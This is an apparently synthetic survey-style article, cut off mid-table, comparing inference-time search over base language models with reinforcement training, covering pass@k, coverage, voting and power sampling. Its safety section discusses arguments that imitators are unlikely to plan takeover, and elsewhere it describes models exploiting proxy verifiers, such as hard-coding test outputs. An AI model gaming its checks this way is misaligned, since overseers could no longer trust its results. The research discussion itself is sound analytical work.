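# Inference-time search and verifier selection as a substitute for reinforcement training of imitative models

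## Imitative models, reinforcement training, and why one might replace the other with search

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most start out as predictors, neural networks that developers train on an enormous body of writing until they are good at guessing how a passage continues. Developers now usually train the model further by rewarding it for answers that turn out to be correct, which has sharply improved models' skill at mathematics and programming. Another way to get better answers from a predictor is to leave it unchanged, have it write many attempts at a problem, and use computing power to compare the attempts and choose among them. Procedures of this kind are called inference-time search, where "inference" means running a finished model as opposed to training it.

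Search appeals to people who cannot retrain a model because they can access it only through a company's interface. It also appeals to some AI safety researchers, who think a model that only imitates human writing is less dangerous than one trained with rewards for results. Search might supply the skills that the imitative model does not learn from imitation.

### Predicting text

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which really came next in the training text becomes more probable. Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole text x made up of tokens x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on:

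p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁x₂) · …

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats a language model as a probability distribution, p, over whole texts. To sample a text from p, the model draws a token according to its probability, appends it, and repeats until the text ends. When the model starts from a problem, p is a distribution over its possible answers. If 3 percent of the probability falls on correct answers, about three samples in a hundred will be correct.

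An imitative model, or base model, is a model trained only to predict text, mostly written by humans, with no reward for outcomes.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement training changes the weights again, this time on the basis of scores. The simplest rewards are those that a computer can check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the ones that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a program matched the model's answer against the known one, or ran the code that the model had written, and also checked that the output followed a prescribed format. DeepSeek's training algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), works roughly like this:

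1. The current model writes a group of answers to one problem, say eight.
2. The checker scores each answer, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If two of the eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers stand 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that above-average answers become more probable and below-average answers less probable, then moves on to other problems.

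The algorithm can't learn from a group in which every answer fails, because no answer scores higher than the others. Reinforcement training therefore needs a model that already solves some of the problems some of the time, as does search.

The plainest objective for such training is the expected reward, E[r(x)], where r(x) is the reward for text x. Korbak and colleagues point out that maximizing this quantity alone causes "distribution collapse": the best possible model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text or texts, and the variety of the original is lost. A common remedy is to charge a price for moving away from the original model:

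J(q) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here p is the imitative model from which training starts, q is the model in training, and the expectation runs over texts x drawn from q. The positive number β sets the price. KL(q ‖ p) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q has moved from p:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ), summed over all texts x

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as q puts more probability on texts that are rare under p. In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) interpret it as the amount of evidence that someone who sees output from q should expect to get that q, rather than p, produced it. The divergence is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-two logarithms. For example, if p gives eight answers equal probability and q always gives the same one of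 them, the divergence is 3 bits, or about 2.08 nats.

The objective has an exact optimum:

pᵦ(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) over all texts, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes one substitution. Writing the reward in terms of pᵦ turns the objective into

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ pᵦ)

The term β · log Z does not depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when q equals pᵦ. Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian inference, in which p is the prior, the reward serves as evidence, and pᵦ is the updated belief.

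If the imitative model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum solves it about 60 percent of the time with β at 0.2 and 99.6 percent of the time with β at 0.1. The correct answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another as they had under p. In theory, then, this kind of reinforcement training reweights what the imitative model could already write. Real training only approximates the optimum, and how closely it does so is an empirical question.

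### Measuring skill and quality

Researchers usually report skill as pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single sample, or as pass@k, the share that it solves with at least one of k samples. If every sample has a 10 percent chance of being right, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@10 is about 65 percent. Pass@k counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which of the k samples is correct. Identifying the correct sample requires a verifier, which is anything that accepts, rejects or scores candidates, such as a proof checker, a set of tests, a trained scoring model or a person.

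The verifier measures a proxy score, which can differ from the true quality its users want. For example, a program with the expected test outputs hard-coded passes every test but fails on any other input. Korbak and colleagues concede that a scoring model trained on human preferences is always a proxy, and that a language model optimized against it can exploit its errors. The KL penalty does not obviously help with this. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues in which explicit penalties increased the proxy reward at the same divergence but did not increase the true reward.

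### The safety argument for imitation

The case for preferring imitative models rests on three premises:

1. An imitative model outputs what people would plausibly write in the same situation.
2. People rarely write catastrophic plans.
3. No training signal rewarded the model for the outcomes of what it wrote.

If the model writes what people would write, and people hardly ever write plans for catastrophe, then any given sample is very unlikely to be such a plan. The absence of outcome rewards matters because these rewards reinforce whatever gets results, whether or not any person would have done it, and so are the usual way for behaviour outside the human range to become probable.

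Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, apply the argument to human extinction. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be a very bad imitation of any human, and all its training pushes it towards being a good one. They contrast this with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

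They also answer six counterarguments, and one of their replies provides much of the support for the second premise. If a prompt led the model to continue a story in which a superintelligent machine seizes the world, the model would write what a human author would write. Human authors do not know how to take over the world, so the story would contain no plan that works. On this view, people's limited ability protects as much as their good intentions do. The argument is narrower than its title may suggest, though, because a faithful imitator would still produce fraud, abuse and bad advice about as often as people do.

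The essay *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* defends imitation by arguing that a model of a person already contains that person's values. This defense requires the model to stay faithful, acting as the person would in new situations and over long runs. Cohen and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will. In a new situation, an ideal Bayesian imitator must assign some probability to actions that the humans it imitates would never take, because its data cannot rule them out.

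The premises describe a purely imitative model, but models can be imitative to different degrees. RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models* lists the usual training stages as predicting internet text, then fine-tuning on examples of instructions with good responses, then reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning still consists of predicting text, and *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) counts it as imitative. But someone chose those examples because the responses were good, so an instruction-tuned model no longer reflects what people in general would write. If the model has also gone through reinforcement learning, the third premise is false of it.

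Training on machine-written reasoning makes the distinction between imitative and reinforcement-trained models even less clear. Byrnes notes that companies often train one model to predict the output of another that reasons well. DeepSeek did something similar within a single project when it built DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. Partway through, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it generated candidate answers, kept the best, mixed them with other material into a set of about 800,000 samples, and trained on that set. A model trained only to predict such text has received no reward itself, but the text comes from a process that rewarded results, and the model's distribution p now describes what a reasoning machine would write. Base models can also pick up such text from their training data, which is a concern for some of the base models that researchers use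 to test search.

### The gap in ability, and search as the remedy

Whatever its merits for safety, imitation alone produces much weaker problem-solvers than reinforcement training does. DeepSeek-R1-Zero allows a clean comparison because DeepSeek applied reinforcement training to a base model with no other training in between, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. As training went on, its responses grew longer and it began to go back over earlier steps, often with a phrase such as "wait". Such long written reasoning is typical of reinforcement-trained reasoners. The finished DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.8 percent with one sample per problem, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), but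 part of that is due to the fine-tuning stages in its training.

Small models show the same pattern. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement training of the base model Qwen3-4B raised accuracy from 7.1 percent at the first step to 41.3 percent at step 50, and then to a plateau of 50 to 54 percent after about 150 steps. These scores are on the training problems, so they are weaker evidence than scores on new problems would be. Some of the early rise may also come from better formatting, since a checker that matches answers will fail correct work that it cannot read. The gain is large even after a generous discount for both. A developer that gave up reinforcement training would lose that gain while its competitors kept it, so purely imitative models might be safe but little used.

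Training that only reweights an existing distribution can still greatly improve a model's success rate, as Byrnes illustrates with an example in discussion with his readers. Suppose a problem takes twenty correct steps in a row, and the base model gets each step right 10 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, which is effectively never. If training raises the chance per step to 95 percent, the model succeeds more than a third of the time, even though the base model could already produce every step.

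At those odds, sampling whole solutions in the hope that one is correct is useless. But if a verifier could check each step as it was generated, search would need an average of ten tries per step, or about 200 in all.

The formula for pᵦ gives the idea a firmer basis because it defines a target distribution without requiring training to reach it. Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of target from the method of approximating it. Reinforcement training fits new weights to the target, while decoding-time methods draw samples from it and leave the weights unchanged. The simplest such method is rejection sampling, which draws answers until the verifier accepts one. With a reward of 1 or 0, this yields exactly the distribution that pᵦ approaches as β shrinks to zero. But if the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, rejection sampling needs 100 draws on average each time someone poses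 that problem.

Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, apply the same reasoning to agents, which are models that act in an environment over many steps. Their method runs several attempts side by side, periodically dropping those that look poor and copying those that look promising, so that the remaining attempts come to resemble samples from pᵦ. On three benchmarks, covering online shopping, science experiments and a crafting game, it beat GRPO once it had enough computing power at inference. This is encouraging for search, but it doesn't test the safety argument, because the estimates of promise came from a separate network trained on rewards, and the method is meant for commercial models such as GPT-5, which are far from purely imitative. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, made a more relevant comparison, between base models and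 reinforcement-trained versions of the same models. They found that the trained versions did better with few samples, but that the base models can catch up when given many.

The first question is whether search over an imitative model can match reinforcement training, and if so, on which problems and with what resources. Imitation was attractive because it lacked optimization pressure, the push towards high scores, so the second question is whether search brings that pressure back.

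Search and reinforcement training share a target distribution, pᵦ. On any one prompt, a search procedure that sampled perfectly from pᵦ would produce the same outputs, equally often, as a model trained perfectly to pᵦ, including any harmful output that happened to score well. Any safety advantage of search must therefore come from something other than the target. Search may shift the distribution less in practice. It also leaves the weights unchanged, so the model remains an imitator on every prompt where nobody runs the search.

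## Repeated sampling: which solutions an imitative model can reach

The simplest search procedure gives the model the same problem many times and collects the answers. Suppose a single sample solves the problem with probability s. It then fails with probability 1 − s, k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − s)^k, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k

If the model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 256 samples have about a 92 percent chance of including a correct solution. If it solves the problem 0.01 percent of the time, that chance is about 2.5 percent, and 10,000 samples raise it only to 63 percent. If s is the success rate per sample, a 95 percent chance of finding a correct solution takes roughly 3/s samples, so each tenfold drop in s requires ten times as many samples.

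A benchmark's pass@k is the average of this quantity over its problems, and it depends on how evenly the model's successes are spread across them. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, give the example of two models that both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. The first solves each problem half the time, while the second always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's pass@10 is 99.9 percent, and the second's is still 50 percent.

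For the same reason, a weak model can overtake a strong one as k grows. Suppose a base model solves every problem 5 percent of the time, and reinforcement training raises the success rate to 90 percent on four fifths of the problems but lowers it to zero on the rest. Training raises pass@1 from 5 to 72 percent, but the trained model can never solve more than 80 percent of the problems. The base model's expected pass rate exceeds 80 percent at 32 samples per problem.

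Nobody knows s exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from a larger batch. They draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct answer. Simply putting c/n in place of s in the earlier formula gives a result that is too low on average. With one correct sample in ten, for instance, half of all groups of five contain it, so the estimate of pass@5 is 50 percent, whereas the shortcut gives 41.

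### How coverage grows

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew as many as 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one sample solves. On most tasks, coverage kept rising across the whole range. Its logarithm often approximately followed a power law in the number of samples, k: log(coverage) ≈ a · k^b, where a is the logarithm of coverage at one sample and the negative exponent b determines how quickly coverage rises.

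The main results in "Large Language Monkeys" did not come from purely imitative models. In the best-known one, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from solving 15.9 percent of real software issues to 56 percent when given 250 attempts. The results on the other four main tasks came from instruction-tuned versions of Meta's Llama 3. The paper also tests eleven base models, most of them small, on two of the tasks. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02 to 7.1 percent on competitive programming problems with 10,000 samples, and Pythia-160M, tiny by current standards, went from 0.27 to 57 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems.

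There is some reason to doubt the Pythia figure. Every Pythia model scored zero on the programming problems, even after 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. Another possible reason is that a model can guess a short numerical answer by luck but is very unlikely to write a working program that way.

### Base models against their reinforcement-trained versions

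In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used repeated sampling to test what reinforcement training adds. They reasoned that if training teaches a model to solve new problems, the trained model should outperform the base model however many samples both receive. They compared the two models in three domains.

| Domain | Starting models | Kind of model | Benchmarks |
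|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B, 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Base | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME 2024, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Tuned | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Tuned | MathVista, MathVision |

Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, with sizes given in billions of parameters. The largest k was 128 on GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on AIME 2024 and AMC23. Base and trained models received the same prompts, without worked examples.

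In all three domains, the trained models were ahead at small k, but the base models passed them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two models with especially strong results on AIME 2024 began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind too.

Comparing which problems each model solved is more informative than comparing their averages. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about fifty consecutive programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including 19 that the starting model had also solved. After training, the model therefore failed to solve four problems in each set that it had solved before, and it solved one new programming problem.

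Yue and colleagues go further and claim that all the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model. Their evidence is based on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. For each of two AIME problems, they sampled 16 answers from the base model and 16 from the trained model, then computed the perplexity of every answer under the base model. The trained model's answers fell in the lower part of the perplexity range of the base model's own answers, so they looked like answers the base model was likely to produce.

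Two problems are weak evidence for a claim about all reasoning paths, and perplexity can hide a rare step because it averages over tokens. A single decisive token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 makes an answer 10,000 times rarer, but it raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token answer by less than 1 percent. An answer could therefore have a perplexity typical of the base model and still contain a key idea that the base model almost never produces.

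Their controlled experiments also give a less uniform picture than the crossing curves do. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, they trained with GRPO and measured the model on 821 held-out competition problems as training went on:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Coverage shrinks as training continues, which supports their account. But at k = 256, three of the six training algorithms they compared matched or slightly exceeded the base model, and on MATH500 all six did, by at most six problems, so the results at that k are best described as a tie.

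The trained model's less varied answers don't fully explain its drop in coverage. When Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of its sampling to match the base model's, it still trailed at large k. The test can also show coverage expanding. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, stayed well above its base model at every k.

### The inference from coverage to "only efficiency"

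Many people draw a simple moral from these curves: the base model can already solve the problems, so reinforcement training adds only efficiency. If that is right, search has everything it needs, because the solutions are there and only have to be found. The inference depends on four premises:

1. With enough samples, the base model solves every problem that the trained model solves.
2. A sample with the right answer reached it by sound reasoning.
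3. Solving a problem once in several hundred samples counts as being able to solve it.
4. Making a solution more frequent does not amount to a new ability.

The overlap on AIME is good evidence for the premise about reach, at least for models of this size on problems of this kind. But the averages can hide exceptions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a base model failed in all 256 samples, and found that training made some of them solvable while a larger number of others dropped out of reach.

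A model can also fail because researchers cap the length of its answers and count any answer that hits the cap as wrong. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) raised the cap for two recent Qwen models that write long reasoning, and pass@64 on the 2026 AIME rose from 40.0 to 96.7 percent. Some problems that seem beyond a model's reach may therefore be solvable with a higher cap.

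### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64 percent chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. Lucky guesses are more likely when there are fewer possible answers. Dragoi and colleagues examined a set of probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. The baseline model, an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, reached a perfect score with 8,192 samples per problem, but random guessing among those 30 values would reach almost 99 percent with 128.

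Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning themselves. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 problems in fewer than 5 percent of its samples, and 24 of these had at least one correct answer backed by valid reasoning. For AIME 2024, they first discarded the problems that the model could sometimes get right without reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. The base model had solved seven of these in fewer than 5 percent of its samples. Five of the seven had a sound solution, and one more had a solution too sketchy to judge. The trained model did no better, with sound solutions for four out of six.

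Brown and colleagues similarly found, when they graded 105 correct answers to GSM8K problems by hand, that more than 90 percent followed valid steps. However, GSM8K tests grade-school arithmetic, and seven hard AIME problems are a very small sample.

The programming results are the best evidence against guessing, because passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible. But the starting models in those experiments had already been tuned, and one had learned from the output of a reinforcement-trained reasoner, so they were not purely imitative. The evidence about purely imitative models comes from mathematics, where guessing is possible.

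In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@K, a stricter measure than pass@k. It uses the same estimator but counts a sample as correct only if both its chain of thought (CoT, the written reasoning) and its answer are right. They couldn't check so many solutions by hand, so they had a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judge each one three times.

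One example of the kind of solution they wanted to exclude comes from a problem about a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola and whose diagonals cross at the origin. The base model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached the correct answer, 480, but it treated the rhombus as a square and placed the crossing point of the diagonals on the hyperbola.

Under plain pass@k, the base model caught up with its reinforcement-trained version, as in the earlier experiments. Under CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data cutoff. The two models differed little on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model needs only a few attempts. The trained model showed no advantage on Minerva, which has many physics questions and free-form answers unlike those in its training.

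Wen and colleagues also explain why a reward for answers alone might improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, samples with sound reasoning will, on average, score above their group's mean, and GRPO will make them more probable. The argument is plausible and consistent with the reweighting view, because it describes how training shifts probability towards sound solutions that the model already samples.

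Taşaltı and colleagues tested three judges, including the one that Wen and colleagues used (R1-distill in the table). They damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways and recorded how often each judge still approved the reasoning.

| Change to the solution | V4-Flash (% approved) | Qwen3.6 (% approved) | R1-distill (% approved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One number altered mid-way | 93 | 98 | 92 |
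| Final answer altered | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Final answer altered wherever it appears | 25 | 54 | 62 |

An error in the middle of the reasoning made no measurable difference to any judge. Even removing the last quarter of the reasoning caused a drop of only 3 to 8 points. The two larger judges mostly checked whether the reasoning agreed with the final answer, so they were more likely to accept a solution when the same wrong number appeared throughout. The original judge approved most wrong answers.

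CoT-Pass@64 also adds little to pass@64 for current models. The gap between the two averaged 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 generation and 4.1 for more recent models. Taşaltı and colleagues conclude that the measure can't settle whether reinforcement training extends reasoning.

That seems right, but their audit does not explain away the gap on AIME. An altered digit is a subtler error than mistaking a rhombus for a square, which the judge did catch. Overlooked errors would also tend to help whichever model reasons worse, so they could make the trained model's lead look smaller than it is. The more serious worry is that the judge may reject sound solutions for being brief. Its instructions count missing steps as a fault, and base models tend to write shorter solutions than reinforcement-trained ones, so part of the lead may reflect more thorough writing rather than better reasoning. Some of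 the base model's successes on hard mathematics are certainly lucky, but nobody has established how many.

### How many samples should count

The result of these comparisons depends on k, and no single value of k is the right one for measuring ability. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) limits k to 32, on the grounds that larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer by luck. In tests of factual recall, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement-trained models had a clear advantage up to 64 samples, which narrowed towards 256. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on some tasks that require tools, the trained model's lead instead grows with k.

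A small k can also make a problem seem beyond the base model's reach when it isn't. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) counts a gain as new knowledge only if the base model finishes eight samples and gets every one wrong. But a base model that solves a problem 5 percent of the time has about a two in three chance of failing all eight.

Dragoi and colleagues suggest reporting reliability directly. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ. Writing G(τ) for that share, they prove that

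pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · G(τ) dτ

Pass@k is thus a weighted average of coverage at every level of reliability. At k = 1, all levels have equal weight. As k grows, the weight shifts towards levels near zero, and at k = 256 the weighted average level τ is about 0.4 percent. Pass@256 therefore mostly measures whether the model ever succeeds.

On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the model before GRPO training solved 14.9 percent in at least 20 percent of attempts, but only 1.1 percent in at least 80 percent of attempts. After GRPO training, these figures rose to 22.7 and 12.0 percent. The starting model was instruction-tuned, so the exact figures may not carry over to a purely imitative one.

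Any choice of k or τ is a convention when judging what a model "can" do. In search, k determines how much compute each problem takes. A success rate of 1 percent is useful to someone who can draw a few hundred samples per problem, but not to someone who can draw only ten. Yue and colleagues defend their own choice with a similar argument. A program that picked words at random would eventually write a correct solution, but only after an astronomical number of tries, whereas their base models needed no more than 1,024.

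Without such a limit, the statement that a solution was "already in" the base model is trivially true. A language model gives every possible next token a probability above zero, so it could produce any text, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Brown and colleagues note that such a model would reach perfect coverage with unlimited samples. Sampling in practice is more restrictive. Yue and colleagues used a common method called top-p sampling, with p set to 0.95. At each step, it keeps the most probable tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability and discards the rest. A solution that needs a discarded token at any step will never appear, however large k is.

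The premise that succeeding more often is not a new ability fails for a similar reason. In the earlier example of a problem that takes twenty correct steps in a row, training raised the success rate from one in 10²⁰ attempts to more than one in three. That is a gain in efficiency, but no feasible amount of repeated sampling could match it.

The experiments do show that on many benchmark problems in mathematics, a few hundred samples from a base model contain a correct answer about as often as the same number from its reinforcement-trained version. Yue and colleagues found that the base model's pass@256 was more than 40 points higher than the trained models' pass@1 on their held-out problems. In principle, a search over the base model's samples with a perfect verifier could gain all of those points.

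Coverage measures how often at least one sample is correct, but the correct sample must still be identified. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, 256 samples will contain, on average, two or three right answers and more than 250 wrong ones. Brown and colleagues found that coverage on MATH rose from 82.9 to 98.4 percent when they increased the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000. Over the same range, the share of problems they answered correctly by voting among the samples or choosing with a trained scoring model rose, at best, from 40.5 to 41.4 percent.

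## Selection without a verifier: voting and power sampling

Without a verifier, a search procedure has to pick a sample using only what the model provides. Majority voting uses agreement among the samples, and power sampling uses the probability the model assigns to each one.

### Majority voting

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, has the model write n solutions to a problem and returns the final answer that most of them reach. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, write the rule as

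â = the answer a that maximizes Σᵢ 1{A(xᵢ) = a}

where A(xᵢ) is the final answer of solution xᵢ, and 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The reasoning does not count, so two solutions that reach 12 by different routes both vote for 12.

The correct answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even if that is less than half. If a model is right 30 percent of the time, a large vote will almost always be right when the errors are scattered over dozens of values, but almost always wrong when one error turns up 40 percent of the time. Suppose a model gives only two different answers to a problem and gives the correct one 60 percent of the time. A vote among 11 samples is right about 75 percent of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 98 percent. If the model gives the correct answer only 40 percent of the time, these figures fall to about 25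 and 2 percent, so extra samples make the result worse.

As the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. A hundred samples are usually enough to find that answer, so more samples rarely change the vote. This helps explain why voting improved so little when Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 samples, even though coverage kept rising.

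Voting is nevertheless a strong baseline. *Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among 16 samples per problem on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Voting raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.6 to 78.9 percent, slightly above the 78.5 percent that its GRPO-trained version scored with a single sample. Voting also brought two other base models close to their trained versions: one scored 67.0 percent against 74.0 for its trained version, and the other 46.2 against 49.2. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, voting raised Qwen2.5-7B only from 27.8 to 28.2 percent, little better than guessing among four options.

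DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a reinforcement-trained model, scored 49.2 percent on MATH500 with or without the same vote. A likely reason is that such models tend to produce the same answer repeatedly. When Ji and colleagues drew eight answers per problem from a GRPO-trained Qwen model, 83 percent were duplicates.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Numbers and multiple-choice letters are easy to match, but two correct programs or two good essays are rarely identical. For programs, Yang and colleagues instead measure the similarity between complete responses and pick one from the dominant group.

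### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, start from the view that reinforcement training mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, making probable outputs more probable still. If so, they reason, one could write down a sharpened distribution and sample from it without training. They chose the power distribution:

p_α(x) = p(x)^α / Z_α

Here x is a whole answer, α is at least 1, and Z_α is the sum of p(x)^α over all possible answers. Setting α to 1 gives the base model. As α grows, the probability concentrates on the most probable answer. At α = 4, the value Karan and Du used for reasoning tasks, an answer twice as probable as another under the base model becomes 16 times as probable.

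A cheaper and much more common way to sharpen a model is to lower its temperature. Sampling at temperature 1/α raises the probability of each possible next token to the power α, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a token. This sounds equivalent, but it acts on one token at a time. Consider a model that writes texts of two letters, with α = 2:

| Text | Base model (%) | Low temperature (%) | Power distribution (%) |
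|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ab | 45.0 | 40.1 | 57.2 |
| ba | 27.5 | 30.0 | 21.4 |
| bb | 27.5 | 30.0 | 21.4 |

The base model starts a text with *a* 45 percent of the time and with *b* 55 percent. Low-temperature sampling squares these two probabilities, which favours *b*, even though *b* leads to two less probable texts. The most probable text, *ab*, therefore becomes rarer than under the base model. The power distribution instead squares the probabilities of whole texts, so it starts with *a* 57 percent of the time.

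Ji and colleagues prove a formula that connects the two methods. Under the power distribution, the weight of a candidate next token t is

p(t)^α · ζ(t), where ζ(t) = Σ p(c | t)^α, summed over all continuations c

The first factor is the low-temperature weight. The factor ζ is large when the token leads to a few very probable continuations and small when it leads to many improbable ones. In the example, ζ is 1 for a and 0.5 for b.

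A toy model that answers "2 + 2" illustrates why looking ahead might improve reasoning. The base model guesses 60 percent of the time, with 55 percent accuracy, and otherwise plans, with 95 percent accuracy. With α = 4, low temperature reduces planning to 16.5 percent of the time, whereas the power distribution raises it to about 55 percent. Overall accuracy is 71 percent under the base model, 74 percent at low temperature and 86 percent under the power distribution.

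The toy model's result depends heavily on its assumption that the planned solution can be written in only one way. If the correct planned solution had ten equally probable wordings, each would have a tenth of the probability, and the power distribution would choose any of them only about 0.1 percent of the time. Real solutions have far more than ten wordings, so experiments are needed to show whether sharpening favours sound reasoning in practice.

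### Sampling by rewriting

Sampling directly from the power distribution is infeasible because Z_α is a sum over every possible answer. But Z_α cancels when one compares two particular answers, x and x′, since p_α(x′)/p_α(x) = (p(x′)/p(x))^α. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method dating from 1953, needs only such ratios. It keeps one current text, repeatedly proposes a change, and accepts or rejects the change at random with a carefully chosen probability. Karan and Du adapted it to language models as follows:

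1. The model extends the current text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at a temperature of 0.25.
2. The algorithm picks a random position anywhere in the text so far.
3. The model rewrites everything from that position to the end of the current block.
4. The algorithm keeps the rewritten text with probability A and otherwise restores the old one.
5. After ten rounds of rewriting, the algorithm moves on to the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

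The acceptance probability is

A = min{ 1, (p(x′)/p(x))^α · q(x | x′)/q(x′ | x) }

where x is the old text, x′ is the new one, and q(x′ | x) is the probability of proposing x′ when the current text is x. The ratio of q values corrects for the fact that the model proposes some texts more readily than others. If x and x′ are equally easy to propose, a more probable text always replaces the old one. At α = 4, a text half as probable replaces it one time in 16.

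A rewrite can start at the beginning, so the algorithm can reach any text from any other. This guarantees that its output approaches the power distribution as the number of rounds increases. But the number required can grow exponentially with the length of the text. Building the answer block by block is meant to help, because each stage begins from a text that earlier rounds have improved.

Because of this rewriting, the method generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rounds per block, B is the number of tokens per block and T is the number of tokens in the answer. For the average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, that is 8.84 times as many. The multiple rises in proportion to the length of the answer, so at the same settings an answer of 6,500 tokens would take about 85 times as many.

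### Results against reinforcement training

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO training on the MATH training problems. They tested both methods on MATH500, GPQA and HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each method submitted one final answer per problem.

| Model | Method | MATH500 (%) | HumanEval (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
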